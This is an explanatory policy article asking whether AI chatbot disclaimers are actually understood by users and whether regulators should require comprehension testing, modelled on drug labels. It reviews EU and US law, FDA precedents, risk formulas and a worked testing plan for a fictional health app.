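In a hypothetical case, a flagged answer is wrong about a third of the time and an unflagged one less than 3% of the time. This difference shows why a warning that appears only on some answers can be worth reading when a permanent one isn't.

There is little direct evidence that people habituate to AI notices. Zhou and colleagues showed their cards to participants once, asked questions minutes later, and say the lasting effect is an open question. Kelley and colleagues advise against repeating vague warnings to regular users, but they base this on which phrases people disliked in a single survey, and people can heed a warning they dislike.

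Some findings are consistent with habituation but don't prove it. In the Searchlight poll, chatbot users knew no more about invented answers than people who had never been shown the notice. But the notice doesn't mention invented answers, which may be why it didn't teach users about them. One respondent to Kelley and colleagues' survey checked everything at first but grew more trusting over time. That could be habituation, or the person could have correctly learned that the answers were usually right.

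The study of refusals by Nahar and colleagues comes closest to an experiment. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, made people more satisfied with rare refusals but not with frequent ones. Repetition may have made the explanation less effective, but it is just as possible that no explanation can make up for a chatbot that keeps refusing.

A proper test of habituation would show people the same notice for several weeks and measure what they understand, and how often they check, at the start and end. An open-book comprehension test can't detect habituation, since participants would do as well after a year of ignoring the notice as on the first day.

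### Has anyone set a threshold in advance?

None of these AI studies set in advance what share of people had to understand a notice for it to pass. Such a study may still exist, and developers may have run some privately. Even the most careful of these experiments tested for differences rather than against a pass mark. Zhou and colleagues registered their hypotheses before they began, and each predicted that one group would score higher or lower than another. Xuan and colleagues marked answers right or wrong, but they compared explanations with each other and did not say how many right answers would be enough.

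A notice can improve comprehension and still fall short of a threshold. Suppose a new notice raises the share of people who know that a chatbot can invent answers from 51% to 65%. With a few hundred people in each group, the difference would be statistically significant and the researchers could fairly report that the notice works, even though more than a third of users would still not know that the chatbot can invent answers.

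The survey figures give a rough idea of the distance. If 51% already know, a notice that has to bring the total to 90% must teach about 80% of the people who don't:

(90 − 51) ÷ (100 − 51) ≈ 0.8

Only 28% correctly answered the question about what a chatbot does when it answers, so a notice would have to teach the answer to 86% of the rest. A well-written notice could do this in a test where people have the text in front of them, because many will read the answer off it. The warning "AI can make mistakes" could not do this because it contains neither fact.

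## Do any laws require that AI disclosures be understood?

A law can require a company to disclose something, to disclose it in a way people can understand, or to prove by testing that people do understand it. US rules on some genetic tests require proof, with a 90% comprehension threshold. Neither the EU nor the US appears to require such proof for general-purpose chatbots.

Laws also differ in what companies must disclose. Most chatbot laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. A user can understand that and still believe that the machine looks up its answers in a database. Even a strict test of whether users understand these notices would therefore show little about whether they understand what a chatbot can't do.

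### The EU's AI Act

Two articles of the EU's 2024 AI Act cover most of what companies have to tell people. Article 50 applies to AI systems that deal directly with people, including chatbots. Since August 2, 2026, a company that offers one in the EU has had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

Article 13 comes closer to requiring a limitation disclosure. It requires companies to supply instructions for use with "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the amended text, the instructions must cover the system's "limitations of performance," including its accuracy, anything foreseeable that could lower it, and known risks to health, safety and rights. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people.

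These instructions have to be "comprehensible to deployers," the organizations or people that use an AI system for professional purposes. A bank that uses AI to assess loans is a deployer, but its loan applicants are not. Someone who asks a chatbot about cough syrup at home isn't one either, because the Act's definition excludes personal use. The people who most resemble buyers of over-the-counter drugs therefore have no right to these instructions. Article 13 also doesn't require the company to check whether deployers understand them.

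The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

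### What counts as a clear notice?

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to inform people in a "clear and distinguishable manner." The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what that means. The Commission approved them in July, and the EU's Official Journal published them on November 12, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

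The Commission considers a notice clear if people can notice it, easily understand it and access it. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is "this system uses LLMs," which doesn't explain what the technology means for the user. The Commission recommends simpler wording for children and people with lower digital literacy. It also warns that if people see too many notices, they can get used to them and stop noticing them, which it calls "banner blindness."

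One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders when users are more vulnerable or more likely to be misled, and gives health, legal and financial advice as examples. Greater risk therefore means that people see the notice more often, whereas for drug labels it means that a larger share of people must understand the label.

In its passages on notices, the Commission doesn't ask companies to test the wording on anyone. A regulator can decide that a notice is easy to understand just by reading it, as the company's lawyers presumably did. The Opill studies show the risk. Many experienced people had read the breast cancer warning on the Opill label before interviews showed that another line on the label was confusing readers.

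A company that wants to omit the notice comes closest to having to prove what people understand. It must "assess and demonstrate" that the average member of its audience would find it obvious, with almost no doubt, that they were dealing with AI. A survey would be a natural way to show this, but the Commission doesn't ask for one.

The Commission probably gives no percentage because it borrows its standard from EU consumer law, which refers to an imaginary "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices states that the average consumer test is not a statistical one, so courts use their own judgment. But such a standard doesn't rule out testing. US law on drug labels similarly refers to an "ordinary individual," and FDA still turned that into thresholds of 85% and 90%.

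A company that violates Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. For small companies the lower of the two limits applies, so a startup with €2 million in turnover would pay at most €60,000.

### A code that asks whether people understand

The EU comes closest to a testing requirement in a voluntary code about AI-generated images, audio, video and text. Companies that sign it have to mark this material and provide a tool that detects the marks. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) defines the marking and detection as effective when people can access the tool's results and understand what they mean. The code has "no quantitative evaluation metric" for this and instead requires a "user-based assessment."

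A company has to make that assessment before release, but it can choose the method. Panel studies of how well people understand the results are optional, and the measure doesn't set how many users to ask or how many of them must understand. The code does require companies that sign it to measure the detection tool's error rate, so they will know how often the tool is wrong about an image but may not know how often people misunderstand the results.

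The European Commission has accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act's rules on AI-generated content. The Commission also contributed a set of icons that anyone can use to label such material. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), tests with users in several EU countries found that people noticed and understood the icons significantly better when they included a word such as "modified." This comparison shows that adding a word made the icons clearer, but not whether enough people understood the clearer version.

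Companies may also design their own labels, and the code's design rules don't require them to test these on users. Researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society, had urged the code's drafters to require user testing before deployment.

### The United States

The United States had no single federal rule on disclosing AI content in media and advertising as of February 2026, as Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, points out. States have passed narrower laws, several of them about chatbots:

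- **California** requires companies that run companion chatbots to give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. Users the company knows to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours.
- **New York** requires a similar notice at the start of a conversation with an AI companion and at least every three hours after that.
- **Utah** has a disclosure law for mental health chatbots.

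A separate California law requires AI-written messages from clinics about a patient's health to carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

All of these laws mainly require disclosure. The "clear and conspicuous" standard is more about whether people see a notice than how they interpret it. California's companion law also requires companies to state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This discloses a limitation, but so vaguely that parents could read it as referring to sexual content, emotional dependence or bad advice.

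None of these laws requires a warning that the answers may be false. In 2025, New York legislators considered a bill that would require one on generative AI systems. Such a law would mostly require what companies already do, which is to show some version of "AI can make mistakes." It would not require them to find out what users think the warning means.

### Medical devices that use AI

The FDA expects more from AI that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends that labeling explain that the device uses AI, how well it performs and what its known limitations are. It also recommends usability evaluation as a way to check that users can understand this information. For some consumer products, however, testing is mandatory.

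One such product is software that looks for irregular heart rhythms in a smartwatch's pulse readings. FDA set the conditions for it in 2018, when it authorized Apple's irregular rhythm notification for the Apple Watch. To sell such software over the counter, a company has to show through testing that people guided only by the labeling can use it correctly, interpret its results and know when to seek medical care. The labeling must also describe situations in which the software may perform worse than expected. FDA's rule applies whether or not the software uses AI, and it sets no pass rate.

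A general-purpose chatbot falls outside these requirements because a product's legal status depends on what its maker intends it for. If a watch tells its owner that their heart rhythm looks irregular, the maker must have tested whether people understand the message. No such test is required for a chatbot that tells the same person their palpitations are harmless, even though that answer may be more dangerous.

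| Rule | What people must be told | Must it be understandable? | Must the company test that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | That they are dealing with AI | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027) | Deployers must be told the system's limits | Yes | No |
| EU code on AI-generated content (voluntary) | Whether the tool found marks of AI | Yes | Yes, but with no pass rate or set method |
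| California's companion chatbot law | That the chatbot is not human and may not suit some minors | It must be "clear and conspicuous" | No |
| FDA's rule on heart rhythm software | How to use it, what the results mean and when it may not work well | Yes | Yes, but with no pass rate |

### Suing after the harm

General consumer protection law applies to chatbots even where no law specifies a notice, and it covers advertising as well as notices. If a company's advertising makes a chatbot sound safe, small print warning that it makes mistakes may not correct that impression.

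A comprehension study would be useful evidence in a lawsuit over such a chatbot, as surveys are in advertising cases. But a lawsuit comes after someone has been hurt, while a drug company has to test its label before the first sale.

### A proposal to test AI labels

Irfan, a lecturer at Wentworth Institute of Technology in Boston, wants regulators to treat labels on AI-generated content like consumer safety disclosures. Companies would need independent tests with published results, and a label that people don't understand would not count as transparency. Irfan proposes three measures:

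- The **comprehension rate** is the share of users who can accurately explain the label in plain language.
- The **false reassurance rate** shows how often a label leads people to a wrong conclusion, such as that anything without a label must be real.
- **Accessibility** covers such things as whether screen readers can read the label and whether it makes sense without color.

The second measure resembles the limit on critical confusions for safety symbols. For a chatbot notice, it would count the users who assume that any use the notice doesn't mention is safe. Irfan doesn't suggest a pass rate for any of the measures, so a regulator would still have to set one.

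Irfan would also repeat the tests whenever a platform redesigns its feed, because a new layout can hide a label that people used to notice. An open-book test wouldn't detect this, so this part of the proposal needs a test in which people use the real screen.

### What patients want from a label

Researchers have asked patients what a label on medical AI should include, but this doesn't measure what patients understand. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues showed 340 US patients simulated labels for an imaginary smartwatch that detects irregular heart rhythms. In one experiment, each patient chose between two versions of the label 16 times. Four kinds of information each raised the likelihood that patients would trust the device by 14% to 19%: regulatory approval, high accuracy, oversight by the patient's own doctor, and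 what the AI adds to usual care.

Patients also rated the labels as easy to understand, but people can find a label clear and still misread it. The only check on whether patients understood the labels correctly came from early interviews, in which four people explained the information in their own words.

A label built around these findings could also mislead. The experiments show what makes patients trust a device, and a company would gladly put all four items on its label. A warning is justified by the harm it prevents, even if it makes the product less attractive. The simulated labels had a section on limitations, but every version included it with slightly different content, so the study can't show what effect a plain warning would have.

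*Building Trust* (2026) describes a study in which 159 Michigan residents received an educational booklet and then met online for five and a half hours of talks and discussion. Afterward, 94% thought it fairly or very true that health systems should tell patients when they use AI. Each participant also had 21 points to divide among ten items that a label might include. Privacy received the most points (500), followed by whether the tool works equally well for all patients (439) and whether it meets safety and effectiveness standards (432).

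Many participants gave safety less weight because they assumed that someone had already checked it thoroughly. The researchers point out that current policy doesn't always justify this assumption. A label would have to correct the misunderstanding, and a company that only asked patients for their priorities might leave it uncorrected. Participants also made the common complaint that a long label might put people off reading it.

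### Objections to requiring a test

The most obvious objection is the cost of testing. FDA spared small drug companies that cost by testing a naloxone label that any of them could use, and the European Commission did something similar with its icons. A regulator or industry group could test one notice for many small developers. The notice could cover only what chatbots have in common, such as that they can make up answers, because their error rates differ so much.

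Companies could also object that they can't run a study for each new model because they release one every few weeks. This is a good argument against retesting for every release but a weak one against testing at all, since a new model often leaves the meaning of the notice unchanged. Like FDA's plan with 23andMe, Article 13 offers a precedent for deciding in advance which changes need a new test. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to list any changes that the company planned at the time of its first assessment.

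A harder objection is that testing could help companies avoid responsibility. After a user is harmed, a company might argue that 92% of people understood its warning, so the user probably did too. But companies can already point to an untested notice, and regulators don't have to treat a passing score as a full defense. The EU's code, for example, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, although authorities may consider adherence when setting a fine.

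Liability can also discourage testing. If a company finds in its own study that 40% of users misunderstand its notice, and the company releases the product anyway, a plaintiff's lawyer will want that study as evidence. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer not to test. As long as testing is voluntary, companies that test take on a legal risk that others avoid, which is a good reason to require it of everyone.

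A badly written requirement could also make notices worse. If a law required 90% comprehension but let companies choose the message, the easiest way to comply would be to tell users very little. Nearly everyone can explain that "AI can make mistakes" means the product isn't perfect, so a developer who chose that message as its communication objective would pass without teaching users anything. The rules for genetic tests avoid this by naming the concepts that customers must understand, including the test's limitations, and a law on chatbot notices would need to do the same.

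## How much misunderstanding of an AI product is tolerable?

Anyone who sets a pass rate for chatbot notices is deciding how many people may come to harm through misunderstanding. Even a 90% threshold could leave six people hurt each year or six thousand, depending on several other numbers. FDA, for example, did not estimate these numbers when it reviewed the naloxone label.

### From a percentage to a number of people

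For a single message in a notice, a rough estimate takes one line:

serious harms per year = users × share who meet the risky situation × share who misunderstand the message × share of those who act on it × chance of serious harm

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and each year 2% of them ask it whether they can safely combine two medicines. Of those, 10% misunderstand the warning about such answers in the chatbot's notice, and 30% of that group act on the answer without checking it. For 1% of those who act, the answer is false and the combination seriously harms them.

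10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 60

So 60 people a year suffer serious harm. If the chatbot had a billion users and everything else stayed the same, including the 90% comprehension rate, 6,000 people a year would.

Turning the formula around gives the share of users who may misunderstand:

tolerable share = tolerable harms ÷ (users × share who meet the situation × share who act × chance of serious harm)

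| Serious harms a year that the developer will accept | Tolerable misunderstanding, 10 million users | Tolerable misunderstanding, 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100% | 1% |
| 60 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1% | 0.01% |

If all 10 million users misunderstood the warning, 600 serious harms would occur, so a developer who would accept that many doesn't need the warning. Ordinary studies are too small to verify the lowest tolerable rates of misunderstanding, because showing that no more than 0.1% of users misunderstand would take nearly 3,700 participants, all answering correctly.

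A bigger product does not necessarily need a stricter threshold. The average user's risk is six in a million a year for both products, and the larger one, with a billion users, also provides a hundred times the benefit. But cutting misunderstanding from 10% to 8% prevents 12 harms a year for the smaller product and 1,200 for the larger one, at about the same cost. Size is therefore a good reason to spend more on rewording and testing, but a weaker reason to raise the pass mark.

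### Which of the numbers are known?

Halving any of the five inputs halves the total, but we know some inputs more accurately than others. The ranges below are guesses, and each row changes one input while keeping the others as in the example.

| Input | Example | Guessed range | Harms a year | What is known for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | None needed | 60 | The developer has the figure |
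| Meet the risky situation | 2% | 0.5–10% | 15–300 | The developer could estimate it from conversations |
| Misunderstand | 10% | 5–50% | 30–300 | A comprehension test measures it. Polls of people who had not just read a notice found about half or more wrong on basic questions |
| Act on it | 30% | 5–60% | 10–120 | Surveys ask about unchecked answers in general, not dangerous ones |
| Suffer serious harm | 1% | 0.01–5% | 0.6–300 | Almost nothing |

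A few hundred interviews can measure the rate of misunderstanding to within a few percentage points, but an estimate of the chance of harm could be wrong by a factor of several hundred. The chance of harm also depends on the model, since an answer has to be false before it can mislead anyone. On the Artificial Analysis test, Claude Opus 5.5's answers were wrong about five times as often as Gemini 4 Argon's. A developer could multiply the harm several times by changing the model, even if the notice and people's understanding of it stayed the same.

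The total is thus a poor forecast of injuries. The formula is more trustworthy for comparing two wordings of a notice for the same use, because the chance of harm is the same for both and the developer doesn't need to know it.

The misunderstanding rate should be the rate among people who face the risky situation, which may differ from the rate in a test on the general public. People who take several medicines tend to be older. If 20% of them misunderstand instead of 10%, the number of harms in the example rises to 120.

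The formula also leaves out people who understand the warning and act anyway. Suppose 10% of those who understand it still don't check, compared with 30% of those who misunderstand:

200,000 × (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) × 0.01 = 240

Most of the 240 people understood the notice. Perfect comprehension would bring the total down only to 200.

A confusing notice sometimes does no harm because few people act on it. In a chapter of FDA's guide *Communicating Risks and Benefits*, the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff describes a study of a court-required disclaimer telling US buyers of dietary supplements that FDA had not evaluated the product's claims. Some readers thought FDA was hostile to alternative medicine. Others thought the product worked so well that FDA tolerated its side effects, which is a critical confusion. The researchers then looked at men deciding whether to take saw palmetto,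 an herb for prostate symptoms. The main danger was that a man would treat himself for months while a serious illness went undiagnosed, and none of the men trusted the herb enough to do that. The same disclaimer might do harm on another product.

### Counting the opposite mistake

A notice can also make people think a product is worse than it is. Someone with chest pain who has learned to distrust chatbots may not ask one, and so may never see the advice to call an ambulance.

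In his talk *The Adequacy of Class Label Communication*, Fischhoff (2011) recommends sorting people by whether they should take a product and whether they do, then deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. He applied this to four saw palmetto labels. For each label, 33% of people should have taken the herb and 67% should not have.

| Label | Take it but shouldn't | Should take it but don't | All wrong decisions |
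|---|---|---|---|
| No health claim | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| A health claim | 45% | 13% | 58% |
| A health claim with a disclaimer | 40% | 14% | 54% |
| A different health claim with a disclaimer | 2% | 1% | 3% |

The label with no claim prevented wrong use as well as the best label did, but it led nine in ten of the people who should have taken the herb to go without it. It is still better than the label with a health claim and no disclaimer, unless missing out on the herb is more than about 2.5 times as bad as taking it needlessly. Adding a disclaimer to one claim hardly helped, but a different claim with a disclaimer almost eliminated both mistakes.

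Fischhoff explains such differences with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how cautious they are. An alarming notice makes people more cautious, so fewer use the product when they shouldn't, but more avoid it when they should use it. A notice that helps users recognize which answers to doubt can reduce both mistakes. The warning cards that Zhou and colleagues tested seem to have mainly made people more cautious, since their trust fell but they did not become more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

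A harsher notice can do more harm than good. Suppose that in the medicine example it halves misunderstanding and prevents 30 of the 60 harms, but also deters 5% of the 2 million users who each year have a health question that the chatbot would answer well. If one in 2,000 of those 100,000 people would have learned that they needed urgent care, 50 people miss that advice. That is more than the 30 harms prevented, so the gentler notice is better.

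People can choose wrongly by following a notice exactly. Eggers and Fischhoff (2007), in *A Behavioral Decision Research Approach Applied to FDA Decision Making*, modeled shoppers who complied with the label of a proposed nonprescription statin. Some took the drug although their risk of heart disease was outside the intended range, and others rejected it although it might have helped them. Women under 55 who smoked were particularly likely to make the wrong decision. All of these shoppers would have passed a comprehension test. Eggers and Fischhoff agreed with FDA's advisers that the drug would benefit the people it was meant for, but found the label inadequate. An AI notice can have the same fault if it tells users to avoid the chatbot for a task the chatbot does better than their alternatives.

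For nonprescription drugs, Brass, Lofstedt and Renn proposed a "value tree" in 2011 that puts benefits and risks on one page. Its main branches are the same for every drug, and each branch has entries for the particular product. Miller, May and colleagues applied it to tadalafil, an erectile dysfunction drug that requires a prescription in Germany, in *Evidence for benefits and risks of tadalafil as a non-prescription medicine* (2023). Six specialists rated how likely each benefit and risk was, and how much it would matter, from 0 to 3. Multiplying the two averages gives each benefit or risk a score out of 9.

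Easier access to treatment scored 5.4, the highest of the benefits. The highest-scoring risk was the interaction with riociguat, at 2.2, below the score of 3 that would usually cause concern. The risk that men whose heart disease makes sex unsafe would fail to read or understand the safety information was scored separately, at 1.0.

These scores are rough. The riociguat risk score rose from 1.0 to 2.2 when the panel voted again after discussion, and a four-step scale can't separate a chance of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand. A tree without scores can also mislead. IMI PROTECT's *A value tree for BR assessment of non-prescription drugs*, which reproduces the version for nicotine replacement therapy, points out that readers may count the tree's four benefits and five risks and conclude that the risks are slightly greater. But an AI developer could draw a tree without scores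 today, before anyone has measured the chance of harm, and it would at least show misunderstanding next to the benefits that might justify it.

### One threshold for everything

The simplest policy is to require the same comprehension rate, such as 90%, for every message and product. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) describes why people want a single acceptable level of risk. Designers get a clear target. Regulators settle the ethical questions once, and their technical staff can then check compliance mechanically. The public can see how well it is protected without studying the technology.

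Fischhoff nevertheless rejects the idea, because people don't accept risks in isolation. They choose between courses of action. A driver who usually avoids risk, for example, may accept more of it to pass a slow car. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a similar conclusion when a court case about vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, led it to look for an acceptable level of risk. It surveyed the standards various agencies used and found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases.

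Borrowing a strict standard from another field would not work either. Fischhoff's example is a limit of one in a million on the chance that someone living beside a plant for 70 years will die from a particular emission. In the medicine example, the average user's risk of serious harm over 70 years is 420 in a million. Even if only one in ten of those harms were fatal, more than 99.7% of users would have to understand the warning to meet that limit.

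A uniform comprehension threshold has the same weakness, because it would allow as much confusion about combining medicines as about whether a chatbot can count the words in an essay. It is easiest to defend as a default for harms that nobody can yet estimate, since a company can't get it lowered by claiming that its product is safe.

### Stricter thresholds for worse harms

FDA raises the threshold with the severity of the harm, which fits the formula better. If a misunderstanding becomes ten times as likely to injure someone, the tolerable share falls from 10% to 1%. But FDA's thresholds vary much less than that.

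Raising the comprehension threshold for one statement can also lower comprehension of the others. Catlin and Brass caution that highlighting one warning may draw attention away from the rest of a label, and that officials and researchers often recommend new warnings without testing them. A developer who raises comprehension of one sentence from 90% to 95% by putting it in bold should therefore retest the others.

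For AI, the bigger difficulty is ranking the harms when so little is known about them. Research beginning with *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) found that people demand more safety from technologies they find unfamiliar, dread, or think scientists poorly understand. Fischhoff gives arguments for and against writing that preference into regulation. Requiring more safety from a poorly understood technology encourages research and leaves a safety margin for unpleasant surprises, but it may discourage new technologies. The case for a safety margin is strong where a mistake could kill someone and weak for a product that suggests recipes.

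### The best wording anyone can find

Another policy is to accept the clearest notice that testing can produce, whatever its comprehension score. FDA allowed this for the step on the naloxone label about calling 911. It had already reduced the label to the information a buyer needs and the minimum directions for an emergency, so little was left to cut.

Which wording counts as "best" depends on how hard someone tried to improve it, though. A company could test two careless alternatives, find that neither does better, and keep its original wording. The policy would need to specify how many alternatives to test and who writes them, and require all the results to be published.

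Even the best-worded disclosure may be useless. Fischhoff's chapter in the FDA guide gives the example of cryptosporidium, a parasite that sometimes gets into drinking water. Water utilities detect it so slowly that a notice to boil water reaches people with weak immune systems too late to protect them, however well they understand it. Fischhoff suggests that policymakers might decide that no notice is adequate in such cases and spend the money on bottled water.

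A chatbot's benefit is often smaller than the one that justified tolerating some misunderstanding of naloxone's label. A person who has overdosed may have no other chance of survival, but someone with a question about taking two medicines together can usually ask a pharmacist. The argument for tolerating misunderstanding is stronger for users who can't easily reach one.

### What is each user owed?

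All of these policies are based on a notice's average reader. But in the first example, all 60 harms fall on the million users who misunderstood, so their risk is 60 in a million a year, ten times the average. As with naloxone, these users may often be people with limited literacy, who would then bear the higher risk each time.

Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He objects to the test often used in cost-benefit analysis, under which a project is acceptable if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do.

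That standard is less absolute than it sounds. Regulators can't ask everyone about everything, so Fischhoff would have a random sample of citizens work through the trade-offs, much like a jury. A technology would also have to satisfy only people with "reasonable" attitudes to risk, so someone who would do almost anything to avoid a small risk could not veto it.

Not everyone has to understand the notice, because a user who misunderstands it may still be better off with the chatbot than without it. FDA's advisers made this argument about the birth control pill Opill and people with limited literacy. The developer has to find out whether users who misunderstand still gain more than they risk, and an average across all users can't show this. A practical way to check is to also set a minimum comprehension level for each group, as has been suggested for drug labels.

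A right to be *informed* would be stricter, but it also needs a cutoff. Fischhoff's chapter counts a notice as adequate if it contains any information that might change the choices of a "significant fraction" of users. It applies this to surgery that clears a neck artery to prevent strokes. The figures are the estimated shares of patients who should decline the operation if they learned of each risk:

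| Risk | Patients who should decline if told |
|---|---|
| Death | 15% |
| Stroke | 5% |
| Facial paralysis | 3% |
| Heart attack | 1.1% |
| Headache | 0.8% |
| Broken teeth | 0.01% |

Telling patients about the risks of death, stroke and paralysis is enough for most. Adding every other risk would make those three harder to notice, but leaving out heart attacks means that about one patient in 90 lacks a fact that should have changed their decision. An AI developer could choose what to tell users in the same way, by estimating how many would act differently if they knew each limitation.

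Fischhoff writes that scientists can reduce the share of people for whom a notice doesn't work and measure the share that remains, but policymakers have to decide whether that remaining share is acceptable. A company that sets the threshold for its own chatbot does both jobs.

### Redesign before warning

Safety engineers usually try to remove a hazard first. If they can't, they put a guard between the hazard and the person, and they rely on a warning only for the danger that remains. A warning comes last because it works only if each person reads it, understands it and follows it every time, and some people won't. Fischhoff and Merz note in *The Inconvenient Public* that people misunderstand instructions, overlook warning labels and use equipment for the wrong purposes.

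Fischhoff's chapter gives the example of paint strippers containing methylene chloride, a probable carcinogen. Researchers estimated how much vapor people would inhale if they read and followed only the first five items on the label. Those readers would have found much more useful advice on one of the six products than on the others. Moving the advice to the top would have improved the other five labels, but a safer solvent would have protected even people who read nothing.

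For a question about combining two medicines, a chatbot developer has similar options:

| Control | What the developer could do | Which input falls |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Take the answer from a drug interaction database that pharmacists maintain, instead of letting the model compose it | Chance of harm |
| Guard | Have the chatbot ask which other medicines the user takes, and decline when it is unsure | Chance of harm, share who act |
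| Warn | State in the notice that the chatbot may make up an answer | Share who misunderstand |

Redesign also protects people who understood the notice and acted anyway. In the version of the example that counts them, a perfect notice prevents 40 of the 240 harms, while a redesign that halves the chance of harm prevents 120. Redesign makes ordinary thresholds easier to defend, too. If the developer will accept 60 harms in the simpler version, halving the chance of harm raises the tolerable share of misunderstanding from 10% to 20%.

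The strongest objection is that guards have drawbacks too. A chatbot that declines too often turns away people it could have helped, and some of them will go to a worse source. Developers also can't redesign for a use they haven't thought of. So redesign alone can't replace the notice or settle how many people may misunderstand it.

A developer could combine the policies by first estimating, for each dangerous use, the tolerable share of users who misunderstand the limit, using a cautious guess for the chance of harm. If that share is between 5% and 20%, a notice tested against a comprehension threshold of 80% to 95% may be enough. If it is below 5%, the developer should assume that no notice will be enough and change the product. The 5% cutoff is a judgment based on how hard it is to test for anything stricter.

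### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Drug studies are a good model for testing a notice but a poorer guide to how much misunderstanding to accept, partly because a drug has a fixed dose. The box holds a certain number of tablets and the label gives a daily maximum, so the manufacturer can estimate how much harm a mistake could do. Nobody can say how many medical questions a day are safe to ask a chatbot, and the risk grows with use. If each unchecked answer has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, a person who acts on one a week has about a 5% chance of serious harm over a year. A threshold that suits occasional users may therefore be far too lax for heavy ones.

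Drugs that move from prescription to nonprescription sale also come with a safety record. The panel that assessed tadalafil could draw on reports covering about 84.7 million patients over 18 years. These included 34 reported problems in men who also took nitrates, heart medicines that are dangerous to combine with tadalafil. Such reports miss many cases, but they give some idea of how often a mistake leads to harm. AI developers, however, replace a model within months, and nobody systematically collects reports of injuries from chatbot answers.

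The formula also covers only one use at a time, and a chatbot's uses are unlimited. Suppose a chatbot has 500 uncommon uses that each seriously hurt two people a year. Together they hurt 1,000, far more than the 60 in the medicine example, but no single use would look important enough to get its own threshold. A drug company that tests its most important messages has dealt with most of the danger, but an AI developer who does the same may have dealt with only a small part of it.

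Finally, the person who is harmed may not be the user. A parent may misread a child's dose, but the buyer of a painkiller usually takes it. A landlord, however, might use a chatbot to write a tenant an eviction letter that cites an invented law. EPA's list of what makes a risk acceptable includes whether people take it on voluntarily and whether they get something in return. The tenant never saw the chatbot's disclosure and gains nothing from its use, so neither condition is met. Users also have less reason to check an answer when a mistake would hurt someone else. If every serious mistake in the example also hurt two other people, the 60 harms would become 180. For uses like these, a developer has a good reason to redesign the product first, since better comprehension protects the tenant only if the landlord acts on it.

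One advantage chatbots have over drugs is that an AI company can change its notice, or the chatbot itself, for every user within a day, while a drug company can't reword boxes it has already sold. The AI company could therefore accept a lower threshold at first for mistakes that people can easily undo, and raise it if harm appears. It would need a way to find out about the harm, because a user who misread the notice may never connect the injury with the chatbot's answer.

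## How could an AI disclosure be tested before release?

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) has published one of the few accounts of a developer testing whether people understand a chatbot's notice. Its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, uses official guidance to answer questions on topics such as taxes and benefits. According to GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), neither a short warning on the start page nor a separate page before the chat was effective enough. The team then moved the warning into the chat as a series of timed messages and asked users to click "I understand" or "tell me more." After this change, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate.

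GDS gives neither the number of participants nor a pass mark. It also changed the question after earlier rounds, so some of the improvement may not come from the notice. The wrong beliefs it found are more useful. Some people thought an answer would be wrong only if they had asked badly. Others thought it couldn't be wrong because it came from GOV.UK, or that they would spot any mistake. Each belief would make a user less careful, so a tester could count all three as critical confusions.

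A fuller test might look like the one below for Tansy, an invented app that answers US adults' health questions. All of Tansy's numbers are made up.

| Step | Who or what takes part | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the messages and set thresholds | The developer, before any testing | Drug labels |
| Test and reword drafts | People in rounds of ten | European medicine leaflets |
| Comprehension test | 600 people | Drug labels, plus the cap on critical confusions for safety symbols |
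| Decisions about one's own question | 250 people who take several medicines | Drug self-selection studies, adapted |
| Questions to Tansy about itself | Tansy | Proposal |
| Limited release | 2,400 users for eight weeks | Drug actual use studies, plus a proposed comparison of notices |
| Retests after changes | Depends on the change | FDA's list of reasons for a new study, adapted |

### Choosing the situations and the messages

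Tansy's developer cannot test every health question, so it has to choose a few situations. It could list situations where a misunderstanding might hurt someone and rank them with the harm formula, using its best guess for each number. GDS made its own choice easier by limiting GOV.UK Chat to government guidance.

Zhou and colleagues based their test conversations on paraphrased posts from Reddit health forums. Such posts are a good source of realistic wording, but the most common questions are not necessarily the most dangerous.

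A general-purpose assistant might warn users that it may make up an answer. Its developer could test whether people understand that warning in situations drawn at random from medicine, law, taxes and other fields. If they understood it in the medical cases but not the legal ones, legal questions would need their own warning.

Suppose Tansy's draft notice reads:

- Tansy can help you decide when you need care.
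- Call 911 if you have chest pain, trouble breathing or sudden weakness on one side.
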